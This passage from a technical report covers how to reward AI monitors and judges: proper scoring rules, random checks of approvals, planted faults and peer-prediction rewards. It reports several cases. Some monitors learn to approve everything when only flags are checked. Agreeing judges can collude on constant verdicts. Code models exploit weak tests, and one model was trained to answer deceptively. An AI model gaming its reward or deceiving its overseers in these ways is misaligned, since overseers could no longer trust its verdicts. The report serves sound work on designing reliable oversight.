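| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 |
| Extra weight on low thresholds | 0.168 | 4.5 |
| Extra weight on thresholds near one half | 0.173 | 9.5 |
| Always saying 28.5% | 0.204 | 0 |

All four rewards are proper, but they produced somewhat different forecasters. The differences are small and may be due to chance, since this comparison used only one training run per reward. Tan and colleagues likewise found that models became relatively overconfident or underconfident depending on which error a proper rule penalized more. A proper rule guarantees only that reporting the honest probability earns the highest expected reward, and training in practice falls short of that optimum.

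The last row shows that calibration error can be misleading, since it is zero for a forecaster that ignores the question. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a model reached a very low calibration error with only a few distinct confidence values, most of them low. The Brier penalty is a better guide because it also improves when the forecaster distinguishes likely cases from unlikely ones.

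However, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) say in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* that reinforcement learning with proper scoring rules degrades calibration in practice. In their tests on American football, training failed when they rewarded win probabilities according to actual outcomes.

If every training item has a label, reinforcement learning may be unnecessary. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, adjust a model directly to lower its penalty under a proper rule. They compare this with a reinforcement learning method in which the model picks an option *a* at random according to its probabilities *p*<sub>a</sub>. It earns *c*<sub>a</sub> − *p*<sub>a</sub>, where *c*<sub>a</sub> is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average update is

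Σ *p*<sub>a</sub>(*c*<sub>a</sub> − *p*<sub>a</sub>)∇ln *p*<sub>a</sub> = Σ (*c*<sub>a</sub> − *p*<sub>a</sub>)∇*p*<sub>a</sub> = −½∇Σ (*p*<sub>a</sub> − *c*<sub>a</sub>)²,

so it lowers the Brier penalty too, but with extra noise from the random choice. *SanSi* (2026) compares both kinds of training in three runs each. Accuracy was about 72% either way, and the calibration error was slightly lower with reinforcement learning, at 6.4 to 9.3 points against 7.9 to 10.0. A monitor that reasons before it states a number may still need reinforcement learning, because the label doesn't show what the reasoning should be.

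### A calibrated judge as a reward

When a judge's output trains another model, nobody has to set a threshold. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge's probability that an answer was correct as the reward for a small model learning mathematics. The judge was their company's 26-billion-parameter model. They corrected its probabilities with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze it.

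On the answers the small model produced during training, the judge's calibration error was 7.4 points, compared with 14.1 for a judge built on the same model but read through its verdict words. Training with the better-calibrated judge raised the small model's accuracy from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the researchers rewarded it according to the correct answers. Training with the other judge raised it to 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges' results was within the noise. So the calibrated probabilities worked well as a reward, but the experiment doesn't establish that they worked because they were calibrated.

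The judge did worse on problems that the small model mostly failed. On average, it gave answers to these problems a 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. A monitor that overestimates correctness in this way would miss faults more often at any given threshold than its stated probabilities imply.

### Wrong labels, rare faults and new data

A scoring rule trains the monitor to predict the label, and the label may be wrong. Suppose reviewers mark 3% of acceptable actions as dangerous. The monitor then scores best by stating 3% for an action that is certainly harmless, and a program with a 2% threshold will flag everything. At a 50% threshold, the same mistakes would hardly matter.

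Another difficulty is that when faults are rare, a useful monitor may get barely more reward than one that gives every action the same probability. Suppose 1,000 of a million actions are dangerous. The constant monitor gives every action 0.1%. The useful one gives 2.5% to 32,000 actions, including 800 of the dangerous ones, and about 0.02% to the rest. At a flagging threshold of 2%, the useful monitor catches 80% of the dangerous actions and the constant one catches none. Under the Brier rule, however, the useful monitor's average reward is only 0.00002 higher, a difference that noise in training can easily hide. Adding more dangerous actions to the training set makes the difference larger, and the designer can correct the probabilities for the true base rate afterwards.

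Low thresholds also require better calibration than most of these experiments achieved. An average error of 4 percentage points is twice a threshold of 0.02, and the average over all items is a poor guide to the error near that threshold. Checking the items near the threshold takes many labels. Of 1,000 actions given a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 20 should be dangerous, but the count could range from about 11 to 29 by chance alone.

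Probabilities that are accurate on familiar data can be wrong elsewhere. Agnihotri and Kapoor's correction, fitted on mathematics, reduced the judge's calibration error on programs only from 16.2 to 14.2 points. Of the programs the judge rated more than 90% likely to be correct, only 74% were, probably because the judge couldn't run the code. Fitting the correction on 100 labelled programs lowered the error to 9.0. Antunes and colleagues found that a correction fitted on artificial data made their model's probabilities worse on public datasets.

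Developers can watch for such changes if they keep collecting labels. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a statistical test that raises an alarm when a model's probabilities stop matching outcomes. The alarm came much later when only part of the data had changed.

A well-calibrated judge can also be easy to fool. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight models that choose the better of two answers by giving each a probability. When the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Most of the other changes, such as adding a false claim that most people preferred the worse answer, mainly reversed verdicts the model had been unsure about. The probabilities can therefore help identify fragile verdicts, but a judge that is calibrated on ordinary answers may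 not be calibrated on answers written to sway it.

### When the decision feeds back into the reward

The separation lasts only as long as the reward ignores what the threshold triggers. Suppose a program flags items at a threshold *t*, and the monitor earns a bonus *k* for each flag, perhaps because flags lead to visible fixes. A monitor that believes *p* can state *t* instead. Under the Brier rule this loses (*t* − *p*)² on average and gains *k*, so it pays whenever

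*p* > *t* − √*k*.

With *t* = 0.5, a bonus of 0.04 for flagging lowers the effective threshold to 0.3. Under a reward for correct verdicts, the same bonus would lower it only to 0.48. The Brier rule is more vulnerable because slightly exaggerating a probability barely reduces the reward. At a threshold of 0.02, a bonus of 0.0004 makes flagging everything worthwhile.

Missing labels can have the same effect. If people check only flagged items and the monitor earns nothing on the rest, its best policy depends on a constant in the reward that would make no difference if every item had a label. With the reward 1 − (*q* − *y*)², every checked item earns something, so the monitor does best to state at least *t* for every item. Without the 1, checked items can only lose reward, so the monitor does best to keep its numbers below *t*.

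Written critiques run into this problem from the start, because no scoring rule covers a whole paragraph of criticism. A critic could attach a probability to each fault it lists, and a person or meta-verifier could check whether the fault was real. But the critic decides how many faults to list. If it earns 1 − (*q* − *y*)² for each one, a longer list earns more, even if the critic gives every fault on it a low probability of being real. If it earns −(*q* − *y*)² instead, it does best by listing nothing. The rule works if someone else supplies the list of possible faults and the critic has to give a probability for every one, but then the critic can't report a fault that isn't on the list.

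## Checking a random sample of both verdicts

A reward for correct verdicts works only if someone finds out which verdicts were correct. Once a monitor is in use, people usually investigate only the items it flags, so they discover nearly every false alarm and hardly any misses. If a designer trains the monitor on these results, a reward meant to treat both verdicts equally will favour approval.

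### When people investigate only the flags

The table shows what happens to a reward for plain accuracy when misses go undiscovered and count as correct approvals.

| Outcome | Reward as designed | Reward when people investigate only flags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | 1 | 1 |
| False alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Miss | 0 | 1 |
| Correct approval | 1 | 1 |

An approval now always earns 1, while a flag earns 1 only if the item is faulty. The flagging threshold rises from 0.5 to 1, so no flag earns more than an approval. In the earlier example of 100 code changes, a monitor that approved everything would earn 100, as much as a perfect monitor. The reviewer who caught 16 of the 20 faults would earn 92.

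Some misses come to light anyway, for example when a program crashes. If people discover a share *s* of them, the threshold is

(*b* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *s*(*c* + *d*)).

A designer who penalizes misses nine times as heavily as false alarms wants a threshold of 0.1. If people discover only a tenth of the misses, the actual threshold is about 0.53 (1/1.9).

Computer scientists know this problem as "apple tasting". *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a seller who can find out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it, and can't sell it afterwards. Tasting corresponds to flagging, and the seller learns nothing about the apples that go to market. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) traces the problem to work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000. It reports that the number of mistakes can grow with the square root of the number of apples, even when some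 rule separates good apples from bad ones perfectly.

Suppose an orchard has 100 trees that each yield 100 apples, and at most one tree bears bad fruit. A seller who learned the quality of every apple after selling it would sell at most one bad apple before avoiding that tree. A seller who can learn only by tasting must either taste one apple from each tree, wasting about 100 good apples, or risk selling all 100 apples from a bad tree.

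Economists and statisticians study the same difficulty under the name "selective labels". A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. These corrections typically give extra weight to kinds of cases with few labels, which is impossible when a kind has no labels.

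A checker can look accurate when people examine only its flags, as moderation on the social network Bluesky shows. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators judged that 83.7% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe, so most of its flags were right. But *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that Bluesky had labelled only 6 of the 27 harmful posts in a random sample, or 22%. With so few posts, the true share could be from about 11% to 41%, but even 41% would mean that Bluesky left most harmful posts unlabelled.

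### Checking a random share of the approvals

Helmbold and colleagues' remedy was to taste a random sample of the apples that the learner expects to be good. For a monitor, this means investigating a random share of its approvals as carefully as its flags, and weighting the result for each sampled approval by 1 divided by that share.

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 items and flags 100, of which 80 are faulty. People then check 2% of the 9,900 approvals, which is 198 items, and find 2 faults. Each checked approval represents 50, so the monitor probably missed about 100 faults. Its precision is 80%, but its recall is only about 44% (80 out of 180), which people could not have estimated by checking the flags alone.

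The same weight corrects the reward. Every approval earns *d* at first, and if a check finds a fault, the designer deducts (*c* + *d*)/π, where π is the share of approvals checked. Under plain accuracy with π = 2%, the deduction is 50, which leaves −49. Approving a faulty item then earns

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−49) = 0

on average, as the designer intended, and the threshold returns to 0.5.

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler alternative, which divides each checked result by the checking rate and gives nothing for unchecked ones. A correct approval would then earn 50 if someone checked it and 0 otherwise. The average reward is still right, but the reward for every approval depends on luck, whereas with the deduction luck affects only the misses.

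Leaving out the weights can badly distort the ratio of misses to false alarms. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by a language model. The auditors found 62 misses and 8 false alarms, a ratio of about 8 to 1. The estimated ratio for the full set was 22 to 1, presumably because the auditors had checked a smaller share of the unflagged records. The recommended next step was to check more unflagged records.

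### How noisy the correction is

Finding two faults in 198 checks is weak evidence of how many faults the monitor missed. The true number could plausibly be between about 12 and 360, which means the monitor's recall could be from 18% to 87%. If there were 100 misses, checking 2% of the approvals would have a 13% chance of finding none of them. Checking 10% of the approvals and finding 10 faults would narrow the range to roughly 50 to 180 misses.

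The noise also affects training. Suppose each update uses 1,000 items and the monitor approves 10 faulty ones. With a 2% check, about four updates in five include no deduction, so those approvals count as correct. The fifth update includes a very large deduction. Smaller checking rates make this worse, and *Don't Match the Noise* (2026) warns that the resulting large weights can make corrections unstable. Standard GRPO would cancel the weights, as it cancels unequal penalties, so the designer has to leave out the division by the standard deviation or apply the weights after it.

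Checking doubtful approvals more often makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose the monitor states a probability that each item is bad, and the 900 approvals with the highest probabilities contain 80 of the 100 misses. Splitting the 198 checks equally between these 900 and the other 9,000 would reduce the typical error in the estimate from about 70 misses to 49. Each miss found must be weighted by the number of approvals per check in its group, which is about 9 in the first group and 91 in the second. The designer should always check some approvals in each group, because the monitor could approve everything in an unchecked group without penalty.

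*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested where to direct checks when training models to write programs. The models could learn to pass a weak set of tests without solving the problem, and a stronger check could expose this for some of the programs that passed. When the researchers checked single programs at random, 46–56% of the outputs late in training still exploited the weak tests. When they checked all of a problem's passing programs, starting with the problems that had the fewest, the exploits almost disappeared within about ten steps, with about half as many checks.

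This is probably because GRPO rewards a passing program most when few others in its group pass. If one of eight passes, it scores 0.875 above the group's mean, and if seven pass, each scores 0.125 above it. All the methods used the same penalty for a program that failed the stronger check, so the experiment is better evidence about where to check than about how well inverse weighting works.

### Planted faults

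Planted faults give much more information per check because the designer already knows the right verdict. If a monitor catches 160 of 200 planted faults, its recall on faults of that kind is probably between 74% and 85%. Planted faults also provide misses to learn from when natural faults are rare.

Planted faults may differ from natural ones. If the planted faults are easier to find, the monitor's measured recall will be too high. If they share a recognizable feature, such as an unusual style, a monitor rewarded for catching them can learn to flag that feature and approve everything else. CriticGPT, for example, left out several types of error that were rare among its inserted bugs.

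People can also treat tests differently from real work. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) mentions online courses in which students grade one another's homework. A student may work carefully on the screening assignments that decide who can grade, then grade the real homework carelessly.

Planted faults are therefore most useful alongside random checks. If a monitor catches 80% of the planted faults but the random checks imply that it catches 44% of the natural ones, the planted faults may be too easy. In the example above, 198 checks would be too few to tell whether they are.

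Neither kind of test stays valid indefinitely, because the monitored model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% after the model producing them became stronger.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that random checks can change auditors' reports comes from a study of human auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom each plant chooses and pays. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different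 arrangement at 473 plants over two years.

About half the plants kept this system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

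Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limits, but the auditors reported a figure 29 percentage points higher. The new arrangement reduced this gap by about 80%.

Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The decrease came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the effect comes from a few extreme readings at plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

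The experiment can't show how much the random checks contributed, because all the changes were introduced together. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not assign it separately. The same auditing firms reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so better auditors don't explain the main result.

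Much of this applies to trained AI monitors. A flat fee means auditors aren't paid for a particular verdict, and accuracy pay based on random checks rewards them for being right. A developer who releases whichever version of a reviewer draws the fewest complaints resembles a plant that shops for a lenient auditor. The Gujarat checks also covered every kind of reading, including those within the limits.

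The auditors, however, knew about the 20% chance of a check and could change their behaviour before anyone caught them. But training changes a model through the rewards it actually receives, so the checks have to find enough misses to affect the updates. The auditors also knew how to measure pollution, whereas a monitor may miss faults because it can't recognize them. On the other hand, a designer can deduct 50 times the normal reward from a model, while a regulator could hardly fine an auditor 50 times the fee.

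### When nobody can settle the truth

For some questions, such as whether a research plan is promising, no investigation can provide a reliable label. If a designer instead rewards two judges for agreeing on each item, both can earn the full reward by approving everything.

Language models find this kind of solution. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model that was rewarded when its answer to a science problem matched the majority of its own answers. It learned to answer 0 to every problem, even when its reasoning had reached the correct result. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains that a change that moves all answers the same way earns reward on every problem, while learning about one problem earns reward only on that problem. For a judge, approving more often, whatever it is judging, would be such a change.

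Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed a correction to agreement-based rewards for people who rate online content. A judge earns 1 for agreeing with a second judge on the same item, minus the agreement expected from how often each judge gives each verdict. The simplest version estimates the expected agreement by taking two unrelated items and comparing the first judge's verdict on one with the second judge's verdict on the other. If those verdicts match, the first judge loses 1. If both judges always approve, they agree on the shared item and their verdicts on the unrelated items also match, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

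The table gives average rewards when 20% of items are faulty and an honest judge is right 90% of the time, with independent errors.

| The two judges | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on unrelated items | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |
| Both always approve | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One honest, one always approves | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Both flag 26% of items at random | 0.615 | 0.615 | 0 |
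| Both reverse their honest verdicts | 0.82 | 0.615 | 0.205 |

The last row shows that agreement alone can't establish which verdict means "faulty". *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) has the same limitation, because its reward for language models also stays the same if a model consistently swaps its labels. A few items with known labels would show which verdict means "faulty".

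The correction also sets the threshold for flagging. Flagging earns more than approving when the other judge is more likely than usual to flag the item, which happens when the chance of a fault is above the base rate. This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives the same threshold as training on equal numbers of faulty and acceptable items. If 1% of items are faulty, the judge earns more by flagging any item with more than a 1% chance of a fault, regardless of how harmful missed faults and false alarms are. The reward for honesty also shrinks to about 0.013, so noise can easily hide it.

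Rewards of this kind are called *peer prediction*. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used one to train language models that answer questions. A separate "expert" model predicts one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's score is the increase in the log probability that the expert assigns to the first model's answer, so an answer that gives the expert no information about the first scores zero.

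Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second round of training restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary judging by a 7-billion-parameter model restored less.

The method worked best when the expert was much weaker than the models it assessed. In another test, scores from a 7-billion-parameter expert had a correlation of −0.16 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for a judge of the same size. When at least half of the four participating models were deceptive, an expert of that size favoured the deceptive answers, while a much smaller expert did better.

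*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) protects against constant answers differently, by adding consistency rules, such as that two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be right. It needs these rules because it searches for a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from the others, and giving every item the same label would make that easy.

### Judges that share errors

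Subtracting the expected agreement doesn't help when judges agree for a bad reason that varies between items. Suppose two judges flag the longer half of all answers, regardless of quality. They agree on every shared item and on half of the unrelated pairs, so they earn 0.5. Two perfect judges would earn only 0.32 if 20% of answers deserved a flag. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest effort earns the most, but their model assumes that only the truth about an item links two judges' observations of it.

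*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The errors of the most accurate judges were more strongly correlated, even when the judges came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Choosing more accurate judges may therefore make their agreement less informative.

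In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), language-model judges predicted which of two product versions had won in past A/B tests on real users. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real results. The paper recommends comparing these two kinds of agreement before treating a consensus as evidence. That comparison requires some items with known outcomes, so a designer who relies on peer prediction still needs an outside check.
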